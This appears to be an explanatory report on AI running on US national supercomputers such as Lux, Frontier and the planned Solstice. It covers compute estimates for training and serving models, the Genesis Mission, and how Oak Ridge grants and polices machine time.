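# State-of-the-art AI on national supercomputers: who controls access, and the risks of misuse and an arms race

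## What national supercomputers are and how AI came to run on them

A national supercomputer is a very large computer that a government owns or mainly pays for, and that a public laboratory or research centre runs. Governments built most of these machines to simulate things that scientists cannot easily test, from the climate to nuclear weapons. Since 2025 some of them have also run commercial AI models. That year OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, installed one of its models on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that serves nuclear weapons research. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, unveiled a platform that gives researchers access to various AI models, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Who may use such models on a state machine, and for what, depends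 largely on what the machines are and who owns them.

### How a supercomputer works

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, that work together on one problem. Each node has its own memory and processors, including CPUs, the general-purpose chips found in any computer. In most of the newest machines, GPUs do most of the arithmetic. These chips perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once. A fast network links the nodes because they must exchange results as they work. In a simulation of the atmosphere, for example, a node that simulates one patch repeatedly needs results from the nodes that simulate neighboring patches. Shared storage holds the input data and the results.

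One example is Lux, which opened to users in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's largest machines, says Lux has more than 500 nodes, with over 4,000 GPUs made by AMD in total. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and its own network connection, and each node has over 24 terabytes of fast local storage. Users can also access Orion, a shared file system of more than 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes).

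Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An exascale machine runs at one exaflop or more, meaning at least 10¹⁸ of these operations a second at high precision. A person doing one sum a second would need about 32 billion years to match one second of its work. The TOP500 list, the usual yardstick, ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve one enormous set of simultaneous equations. The current leader, China's LineShine, solved a set with 37.6 million unknowns, according to data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). The standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations for n unknowns, or some 3.6 × 10²² here, so at LineShine's 2.198 exaflops the run must have lasted about four and a half hours. That speed is about 80 percent of the machine's theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).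 The peak assumes that all the chips work at once without ever waiting for data, which no real program achieves.

Precision makes a much larger difference. Physics simulations rely on FP64, which uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. Neural networks need far less precision, so AI developers often use FP8 or even FP4, whose four bits can represent only 16 different values. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. A figure in exaflops therefore means little without the precision. One of Lux's GPUs does 78 trillion operations a second at FP64 and 5,000 trillion at FP8, 64 times as many, so Lux can rank only 14th on the TOP500, well short of exascale, while Oak Ridge rates it at 20 exaflops for training AI.

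### Training, inference and weights

An AI model like ChatGPT's consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. To find good weights, the computer trains the model by running it on a batch of examples and measuring how far off its predictions were. It then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months on many GPUs, connected by a fast network because they share the work and have to exchange results at every step.

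Inference is the use of a finished model. The computer runs the model without changing its weights and produces an answer one fragment of a word at a time. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, and one or a few nodes can often handle it. The total amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users, and it grows faster with agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or the internet. An agent may run inference for hours on one task.

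Control of a model depends mainly on who holds its weights. Anyone with the weights file can run the model on any machine with enough memory and can train it further. A public laboratory can therefore run a leading model (one of the most capable at a given date) on its own site without being able to build one. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone have the file, or make an agreement with a company that keeps its weights private.

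Most of the hardware was in place before the AI models arrived. Oak Ridge used GPUs at scale in its Titan supercomputer in 2012, when such machines mainly ran simulations. Its next flagship, Summit, added faster memory and faster links between GPUs in 2018, and in 2022 Frontier became the first machine to reach one exaflop at FP64. These changes also suited neural networks, which rely largely on the same kind of arithmetic as simulations. The priorities changed with Lux, whose AMD chips mainly offer speed at low precision.

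### Who owns and runs the American machines

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the national laboratories but hires contractors to run most of them. UT-Battelle, a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, runs Oak Ridge, and its employees operate Frontier and Lux. The department decides what the machines are for and pays for most of them, while the contractor's staff deal with the users.

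Two branches of the department own supercomputers. The Office of Science has the open-science machines, which are used for unclassified research. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility is one of its "user facilities", where outside scientists can apply for computing time. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal, has the machines at the weapons laboratories. Its classified machines are on secret networks, open only to people with a security clearance and a need to know.

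Weapons and science supercomputers use much the same hardware. El Capitan, the NNSA's largest machine, and the Office of Science's Frontier and Aurora all use the same Cray EX design and the same type of internal network from the manufacturer HPE, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). On the November 2026 TOP500 they ranked second, third and fourth, with measured speeds of 1.809, 1.353 and 1.012 exaflops. Weapons computers differ from science computers in who owns them and which networks they are connected to, and the speed rankings don't show either difference.

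| Machine | Owner | Operating laboratory | Chips | Theoretical peak, in exaflops | Status in late 2026 | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | DOE Office of Science | Oak Ridge | AMD EPYC CPUs, MI250X GPUs | 2.06 at FP64 | Running | Outside researchers, by application |
| Aurora | DOE Office of Science | Argonne | Intel Xeon Max CPUs, Data Center GPU Max | 1.98 at FP64 | Running | Outside researchers, by application |
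| El Capitan | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A (CPU and GPU in one) | About 2.8 at FP64 | Running | Cleared users with a need to know |
| Venado | NNSA | Los Alamos | Nvidia Grace Hopper | – | Running, on a classified network | Cleared users with a need to know |
| Lux | DOE, with AMD as co-investor | Oak Ridge | AMD EPYC CPUs, MI355X GPUs | 0.317 at FP64; 20 at FP8; 40 at FP4 | Open since November 2026 | Genesis Mission projects; paying partners |
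| Equinox | DOE partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 2,200 together with Solstice, precision unstated | Due in 2026; still in planning in June | DOE researchers (planned) |
| Solstice | Unclear; DOE partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | See Equinox | Planned | DOE researchers (planned) |
| Discovery | DOE Office of Science | Oak Ridge | AMD EPYC CPUs, MI430X GPUs | – | Delivery due in 2028 | Outside researchers (planned) |

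HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives the peaks for Frontier and Aurora and Nvidia's claim of 2,200 exaflops for the two Argonne machines. El Capitan's peak is derived from the estimate in TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) that its measured speed is about 64 percent of its peak. By these figures, the two Argonne machines together would be almost 800 times as fast as El Capitan, but they would not have that advantage in physics. HotHardware thinks Nvidia's figure is almost certainly for FP4 or FP8 calculations, though it still expects Solstice to beat El Capitan at AI work.

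Argonne's plans are also the least settled. In October 2025, the Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that construction for Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026. In late June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory still described both Equinox and Solstice as being in the planning stages. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice. Argonne may have partly answered this in July, when it asked companies and universities how they might help build a centre of 100,000 GPUs with Nvidia as the chip supplier. The laboratory expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months, as Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. The site, size and supplier all match Solstice, so this is probably the same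 project or its successor. A machine funded this way would be national only in a loose sense, because its investors would probably want some say over who gets to use it.

The weapons side is also expanding. The NNSA expects two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028. Both are to use an Nvidia platform meant to run simulations and AI agents on the same hardware (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

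### The Genesis Mission

Most of these new machines belong to the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump created on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). At its launch, the Department of Energy (2025) said the programme aimed to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order requires the Secretary of Energy to build and run an "American Science and Security Platform" that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and the federal government's scientific datasets. The platform will also have AI models for particular sciences, trained partly on that data, and agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate the steps between them. It includes robotic laboratories and production equipment so that an AI system can direct experiments as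 well as propose them. The order brings "national security sites" into the effort along with universities and companies.

Trump set deadlines for most of this. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers, including industry's, and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. He had to review the robotic laboratories within 240 days. By day 270, 21 August 2026, he had to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge, if funding allowed.

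The order's access rules are brief. They require "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators, and uniform security rules for anyone from outside the government. The Secretary has to write the procedures. The platform must also follow existing law on classification, privacy and export control, but the order does not list prohibited uses or set a separate rule for commercial models. Those limits have to come from a laboratory's own policies, a contract with the model's developer or other law.

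In the order, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. McKenzie (2025) reported that members of his administration also compared it to the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project comparison has a historical basis, since the department and its laboratories grew out of that project, but it is a rather weak description of how Genesis works. The Manhattan Project was secret and ran on government money, whereas Genesis publicly seeks private partners. The order provides no money of its own, so nearly everything in it depends on what Congress appropriates.

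### The programme after one year

By its first anniversary, the programme had many projects and an unsettled budget. The department announced the first 278 projects at a summit in Washington in July 2026, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026), and by November TechRadar put the first-year total at 297. Three of the projects with time on Lux deal with fusion plant design, new materials and river flow forecasting. The programme's wider list of national challenges is not all civilian. According to Burt, it includes detecting biological threats early and designing weapons systems faster.

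Officials say around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies' share includes computing time, access to models and "tokens", the units in which AI firms bill for text. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits and $20 million in engineering and support, according to Burt. These pledges have some value to researchers, but the dollar figures depend on what each company charges for its own products.

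Even the number of partners is uncertain. According to Burt, the programme's consortium had more than 340 members in July, including 157 companies and 142 universities. FedScoop reported about 40 participating organisations for that month and about 70 by November. The two sources presumably counted different things, perhaps everyone who signed up in Burt's case and only active participants in FedScoop's.

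Congress has been less supportive than the agencies. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request, FedScoop reported in November. A Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices at roughly $467.8 million, which is much less than the request, though the two figures don't cover quite the same thing. Neither figure was law then, and the department was running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December.

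Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that funding limits its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to the programme, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The suspicion is understandable, because agencies had promised Genesis billions when Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for it, and at least some of that money presumably has to come from their existing budgets.

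## How much advanced AI a public machine could train or run

A government laboratory that wants advanced AI on its own supercomputer can train a new model or run an existing one. Training takes far more computation, so a machine that would need years to train a leading model can run hundreds of copies of one. Rough calculations for Lux, the new Oak Ridge machine, show the size of the difference.

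### How long a training run takes

A dense model uses all of its weights for every piece of text it processes. For such a model, the arithmetic in a training run is roughly:

compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the model to find how the error depends on each weight and on the intermediate results, which takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

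The time depends on the machine:

time = compute ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

The share is always well below 100 percent, partly because of the network. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model processes 16 million tokens in each training step. At its peak speed, Lux would finish the arithmetic for one step in about a second. The nodes then combine their proposed changes to the weights, which total 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the eight GPUs in a node split the work, each has to send about 100 gigabytes. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists a 400-gigabit network link for each GPU, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about two seconds. Programmers can hide part of the delay by sending some changes while the GPUs are still computing others, but in this example the network would still keep Lux below half its peak speed.

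A share of 35 percent seems a reasonable assumption, then. At that share, Lux's peak of 20 exaflops at FP8 becomes 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, and training the example model takes about 20 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take Lux about 33 days. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take Lux about 2.3 years.

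Both totals are estimates by outsiders, because neither company has published its own. The share of peak performance is also uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40 percent for large industrial runs. At that share, the times would fall to 29 days and two years. But a run that needs 16-bit numbers throughout would take about twice as long on Lux as one at FP8.

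The bigger problem is that these times assume a run gets the whole machine. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour), and the Genesis Mission gets only half of them. The GPT-4 run would use about 400,000 node-hours, almost a quarter of the programme's annual share, and the Grok 4 run would use nearly six years of that share. Oak Ridge also warns that even a "full system" job may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs, because some nodes must run permanent services.

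Grok 4 is no longer a good guide to the largest runs either. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite. If that rate has held since Grok 4, the largest run in late 2026 would need around 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take Lux 16 years. This is an extrapolation, but it would have to be more than ten times too high for Lux to finish in a year and a half.

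### How companies overtook governments

Public machines were once large enough for this kind of work. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched the web in consecutive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of possible systems, and checked each one by hand. They included only systems that had AI chips and, when they opened, were at least 1 percent as fast as the fastest AI supercomputer at the time.

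The fastest machine in the dataset was Oak Ridge's Summit in 2019 and, as late as June 2023, Oak Ridge's Frontier. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips. El Capitan, the fastest public machine, had 22 percent of Colossus's speed. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public systems 1.9-fold. Over the same period, companies' share of total AI computing power rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent.

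Much of the gap between public and private machines is due to spending. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan. Governments also tend to build a few research machines, while a large technology company may build dozens because it must serve millions of users as well as train models.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The shift toward private ownership is much more certain. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are mostly private, and Pilz and colleagues think their figures may understate the shift. A public body can also rent chips from a company instead of owning them, but renting more than a few thousand is expensive even for a short period, at least for academic researchers.

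The gap has widened since then. AI sites are commonly compared in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP8. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the largest site would reach 500,000 H100 equivalents in June 2026 and a million in June 2027. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them worked, now estimates that Colossus 2, another Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 1.475 million. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second at 1.019 million, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic at 818,000, and a Meta site and a Microsoft site at about 770,000 each.

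Lux has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s at FP8, less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site Huawei runs at Horinger, China, at 7 percent of Colossus 2, which would still make it about ten times as powerful as Lux. The record for computing power has been doubling every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). An error of that size would hardly matter next to a gap of more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI also notes that a site may split its chips among many jobs and users, so Colossus 2 may not use all of its chips for one training run.

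### What Solstice would change

Solstice, planned for Argonne, is the only American public project on the same scale as the private sites. The Department of Energy first announced it with Blackwell GPUs, but by May 2026 Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, was describing a machine with 100,000 next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs and a speed of 5,000 exaflops, according to Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*.

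Buck did not give the precision, but the chip's specifications show that it was FP4. Nvidia lists 50 petaflops for one Rubin GPU at FP4, which comes to 5,000 exaflops for 100,000 GPUs. This is a "sparse" figure for inference, which counts operations the chip can skip because some of the weights are zero. For training at FP8, without counting skipped operations, the figure is 17.5 petaflops per GPU, or 1,750 exaflops for Solstice. At FP64 it is only 33 teraflops per GPU, or 3.3 exaflops in total.

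Buck also said that 5,000 exaflops was five times the entire TOP500 list combined, presumably counting the listed machines' low-precision speeds. The speeds on the list itself add up to far less than the 1,000 exaflops this implies. Even 500 machines as fast as LineShine, the leader, would total only about 1,100 exaflops, and TOP500 reported that just five machines exceeded one exaflop in June 2026. At FP64, Solstice would have a somewhat higher peak than El Capitan, far short of five times the whole list.

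The older figure from Nvidia (2025), 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and the smaller Equinox combined, works out the same way. Divided among 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, it is 20 petaflops each, which matches the chip's sparse FP4 speed. The dense FP8 speed is a quarter of that, so Equinox would have about 50 exaflops for training.

With these corrections, the training formula gives the following times, assuming the whole machine runs at 35 percent of its peak speed. The peak speeds for Frontier and El Capitan are for 16-bit numbers and come from Pilz and colleagues' data. El Capitan's chips also support FP8, which could roughly halve its training times.

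| Machine | Peak for training, in exaflops | GPT-4's estimated compute | Grok 4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14.4 at 16 bits | 46 days | 3.1 years |
| El Capitan | About 44 at 16 bits | 15 days | 1 year |
| Lux | 20 at FP8 | 33 days | 2.3 years |
| Equinox (not yet open in June 2026) | About 50 at FP8 | 13 days | 11 months |
| Solstice (planned) | 1,750 at FP8 | 9 hours | 9 days |
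| Colossus 2 (private) | About 2,900 at FP8 | 5 hours | 6 days |

No American public machine now running could match a leading company's training run in a useful time. El Capitan comes closest, but it would have to stop its weapons simulations for about a year (or perhaps half a year at FP8) to repeat a run from 2025. A run with as much compute as GPT-4's is much more realistic. It would probably produce a better model than GPT-4, because developers now get more from the same amount of compute, but that model would still be well behind the leading ones.

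If it is built, Solstice could match a private run. It could complete even the extrapolated run of late 2026 in about two months. At FP8 it would have about 880,000 H100 equivalents, which would rank it third among today's sites, but at 16 bits it would have only about 400,000. Competing sites will probably be much larger by the time it opens. Epoch AI projects that a Meta site will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028.

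Electricity is another constraint. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* described Solstice as a 200-megawatt system when it was planned to use Blackwell chips. Nvidia's reference design for Rubin runs 40,000 GPUs on 100 megawatts, so 100,000 GPUs would need about 250 megawatts. Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts.

Being able to complete a single large training run also isn't enough to keep up with the companies, because developers try out many smaller models before they commit to a large one, and some large runs fail. Between 2019 and 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, the largest industrial machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A laboratory whose machine could barely manage the final run would have little computing capacity left for the experiments needed to prepare for it.

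Public machines are clearly large enough for smaller training jobs, such as adapting an existing model to a science. Buck described an Nvidia model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 papers about fusion, which gives fusion researchers a specialised agent to question. If an average paper has 10,000 tokens and the model has 100 billion parameters, training on all the physics papers once takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Lux could do that in less than half an hour, though the real job would take longer because it would involve several passes and a lot of testing.

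### Physics machines and AI chips

A machine's suitability for AI also depends on how its chips divide their capacity between high and low precision. Oak Ridge designed Frontier mainly for simulation, and much of its hardware is unused when it only trains neural networks. Frontier is about seven times as fast at 16 bits as at FP64, while Lux is 64 times as fast at FP8 as at FP64. Lux has a higher peak speed for AI training than Frontier, with about 4,000 GPUs to Frontier's roughly 38,000, but its measured speed in the TOP500's FP64 test is only about a sixth of Frontier's.

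The way laboratories schedule their machines also makes it harder to run AI services. A simulation usually waits in a queue, runs for some hours and ends, but a model that answers questions all day has to stay in memory and respond at once. Lux supports both, using one program, Slurm, to manage the queue and another, Kubernetes, to keep services running. Its operators will adjust the share of nodes for each as demand changes.

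Researchers have already used Frontier to train models with a trillion parameters, TechRadar noted when Lux opened. But a model's size is a poor guide to how much training it received. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training a dense trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about nine months on all of Frontier. The experiments therefore probably tested whether the software and network could split such a large model across thousands of GPUs. They are weak evidence that Frontier could produce a fully trained model that competes with a company's.

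In a more recent trial, Oak Ridge researchers connected Frontier to Google's AlphaEvolve to try to make the machine's ordinary scientific software run faster and use less energy. AlphaEvolve is an AI system that generates many variants of an existing program so that researchers can test which are better. Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told the government technology outlet MeriTalk that some work that could take months or years now took "something like days".

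AlphaEvolve needed a good deal of guidance. Hernandez's team had to define the goal carefully and write scoring rules that rewarded correct results. They also steered it towards mixed precision, in which a program uses 64-bit numbers (FP64) only where rounding errors would matter and shorter numbers elsewhere. Experts still had to test and review the code before anyone could use it. Hernandez's account is encouraging, but he is a member of the project and gives no measured speed-ups for particular programs, so it is hard to say how much faster Frontier's software became.

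Mixed precision could become much more important because chipmakers are putting less emphasis on FP64. Supercomputers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, one of the three weapons laboratories, simulate how hypersonic nuclear weapons would move through the atmosphere and what happens if one warhead explodes near another. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's supercomputing team, called the outlook for suitable chips "a bit stressful" in Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026). Chip analyst Ian Cutress told Reuters that the FP64 performance of Nvidia's Rubin had declined by some measures and that this worried many scientists in the field.

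The specifications support the concern. One Rubin GPU does 33 teraflops at FP64, less than half the 78 teraflops of the AMD chip in Lux. That AMD chip is also mainly an AI chip. Rubin is about 530 times as fast at FP8 as at FP64.

Nvidia disputes that it has abandoned physics. Daniel Ernst, who runs its supercomputing products, told Reuters that the company wants a balanced chip that can run real scientific programs alongside AI. His argument is partly fair, because many simulations spend more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic. A Rubin GPU reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Lux's GPUs, so these simulations could run faster on Rubin despite its lower FP64 peak, but programs limited by FP64 arithmetic would not.

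Public centres are still buying the chip. Nvidia (2026) says Vera Rubin will power Blue Lion at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, Doudna at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and new machines at Los Alamos. The company emphasises the chip's "native" FP64 support and says a rack of up to 144 GPUs delivers 5 petaflops at that precision. A centre would need about 400 full racks to match Frontier's peak.

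Sandia is testing alternative chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, that can calculate at FP64 and reconfigure themselves while a program runs. In May 2026 they passed a set of general supercomputing tests, and the laboratory planned to decide in the autumn whether to try them on problems closer to its weapons work. AMD is releasing a version of its chips for scientific computing, presumably the MI430X, which Oak Ridge has chosen for Discovery, its next large machine. Laboratories may have separate machines for physics and AI, as Oak Ridge already does to some extent with Frontier and Lux, or they may have to rewrite a lot of old software.

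### How many copies a machine could run

Running a finished model is much easier than training one. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte. A Lux node has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. Each node can therefore hold a copy with 1.3 terabytes left over, and the whole machine can hold about 500 copies.

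Lux's computing speed sets an upper limit on how fast these copies can produce text. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with about six in training, which also needs a backward pass. Most of today's largest models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token. If 50 billion of the trillion are active, each token takes 10¹¹ FLOP, and Lux could produce at most 200 million tokens a second at its full FP8 peak.

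In practice, it would fall far short of that, mainly because of memory. The GPUs have to read the active weights from memory for each token of an answer. The computer handles many requests together so that the GPUs can read the weights once for all of them. But different requests activate different weights, so for a large group the GPUs soon have to read nearly the full terabyte. At every step, they also have to read each request's own working memory of the text so far.

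If each request is a long agent task that needs 5 gigabytes of working memory, a node has room for about 260 requests. Its memory is then full, and its GPUs have to read all 2.3 terabytes at each step to produce one token per request. Together they can read 64 terabytes a second, enough for about 28 steps. That gives roughly 7,000 tokens a second per node and 3.6 million for all of Lux, less than 2 percent of the limit set by arithmetic. Shorter requests would raise the total considerably because more of them would fit in memory, though software delays would lower it.

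Running a model depends less on the network between nodes than training does, as long as each copy of the model stays within one node. A copy's GPUs have to exchange results many times for each token, and the links between nodes are about 160 times slower than a GPU's own memory. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with more than about 2.3 trillion parameters would not fit in one node. It would have to use several nodes or fewer bits per parameter, and either could make it slower or less accurate.

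Even with the memory limits, Lux could work on about 130,000 long tasks at once, each at 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. If Solstice also used eight GPUs for each copy of the model, it could run 12,500 copies and work on more than three million such tasks at once.

A laboratory can keep a copy of a trillion-parameter model running all year on one node, working on hundreds of tasks at once. This uses 8,760 node-hours, or a quarter of a percent of what Lux offers. Besides the node, the laboratory needs only the model's weights, which it can download or get through an agreement with the developer. It doesn't need the training data or a company's research staff, and it doesn't have to wait years for a result.

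Large numbers of copies are therefore a much nearer prospect than a government-trained rival to the leading models. People's capacity to check what the copies produce may be the harder limit. Hernandez told MeriTalk that AI can already generate so much that "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it". His team was describing early trials, not 130,000 agents running on one machine.

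## How time on the open-science machines is granted and policed

Researchers get time on an open-science machine by applying for an allocation, a grant of machine time counted in node-hours. Suppose a university team wants to use Frontier at Oak Ridge to train an open-weight model further on virus genomes, so that it can predict which mutations would help a virus evade a vaccine. The rules require reviewers to judge the team's science, export-control staff to look at its plans, and officials to check the people who will log in. The project is a fair test of these rules because its predictions could help vaccine makers but could also help someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

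### Four routes to machine time

The team must first choose a programme, which determines how much time it can get and who decides. The largest, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), covers Frontier and Argonne's Aurora. Researchers in any country can apply, whoever funds them. One astrophysics project, led by Brant Robertson at UC Santa Cruz, won 470,000 node-hours of Frontier's time, according to INCITE (2026). For 2027, INCITE may allocate up to 60 percent of the time on each machine, and it expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours.

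The Department of Energy has more direct control over the Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC. The programme favours risky projects with large potential benefits in areas related to the department's mission, and also supports work on national emergencies. It gets 10 to 30 percent of the time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines, according to the department's *Proposal Submission Information*. The department's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists ALCC's share of Frontier as 20 million node-hours and limits each project to 2 million. Frontier's 9,408 nodes would provide about 82 million node-hours in a year of continuous use, so ALCC has roughly a quarter of the machine's time.

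Teams can now request up to three years of ALCC time, but they must submit a renewal proposal for each year after the first, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The Department of Energy also takes back time from projects that are slow to use it. Under the rules in its *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10 percent of its allocation by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of what was left.

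Awards under the director's discretionary programme, which has about 10 percent of Frontier's time, are much smaller. A typical award is 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, according to the facility's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* Researchers can apply at any time of year, often to prepare their software for a larger award. A typical award could still be enough for the virus team. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 16,000 node-hours if Frontier's GPUs reach 35 percent of their 16-bit peak.

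The Genesis Mission has half the time on Lux, but the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility does not say who divides that half among projects. The programme's main call for proposals offers about $294 million in total, from which small teams can get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). Researchers don't have to be US citizens, and a foreign institution may join a team but not lead it.

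| Programme | Share of machine time | Size of award, in node-hours | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | Usually 500,000 to 2 million | Managers of INCITE and the two computing centres |
| ALCC | 10–30% of Frontier, Aurora, Polaris and Perlmutter | At most 2 million on Frontier | Department of Energy |
| Director's discretionary | About 10% of Frontier | Typically 15,000 to 20,000 | OLCF's Resource Utilization Council, with outside referees |
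| Genesis Mission | Half of Lux | – | Not stated by Oak Ridge |

### How reviewers choose

An INCITE proposal goes through two reviews. An international panel of scientists judges the merit of the research, the method and the team, and whether the requested time is reasonable. Staff at the computing centres then judge whether the software is ready and suits the machine. A committee of INCITE's manager and the centres' senior managers makes the awards, based mainly on the research's potential impact. Multi-year projects must show each year that they have met their milestones.

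Outside experts also review ALCC proposals, but so do the department's own programme managers, and the department's priorities count in the final choice. If an INCITE panel rejected a project that the department badly wanted, officials could give it machine time through ALCC. They could, for instance, use ALCC to favour particular kinds of AI work without changing INCITE's rules.

The discretionary programme has a more technical review. OLCF asks referees whether a scientific project's software can use more than 20 percent of Frontier, makes good use of the GPUs and can manage its jobs automatically. Teams that only want to develop or test software can also apply.

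### From award to account

After a project wins an award, its principal investigator, the scientist who leads it, must sign OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) before anyone can log in. In it, the investigator promises to keep all work within the approved project, report any change of scope and identify any proprietary or sensitive information. OLCF staff and subcontractors may see that information when they help the project, unless the investigator objects to a particular subcontractor.

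Oak Ridge's export-control office then reviews the project description to determine whether the project will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data. If it will, OLCF's security team arranges a call with the investigator to discuss how to protect the data. The investigator must also complete an identity check through the laboratory's personnel system, which may take 15 days or more.

Every institution with people on the project, including the investigator's own, needs a user agreement with UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory. INCITE warns that a university that doesn't sign in time may put its award at risk.

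Team members can apply for accounts only after that. The investigator approves each account, and foreign nationals go through an additional check that takes 15 to 35 days. Users log in with a personal PIN and a one-time code from a token. They may not share accounts and must reapply every year.

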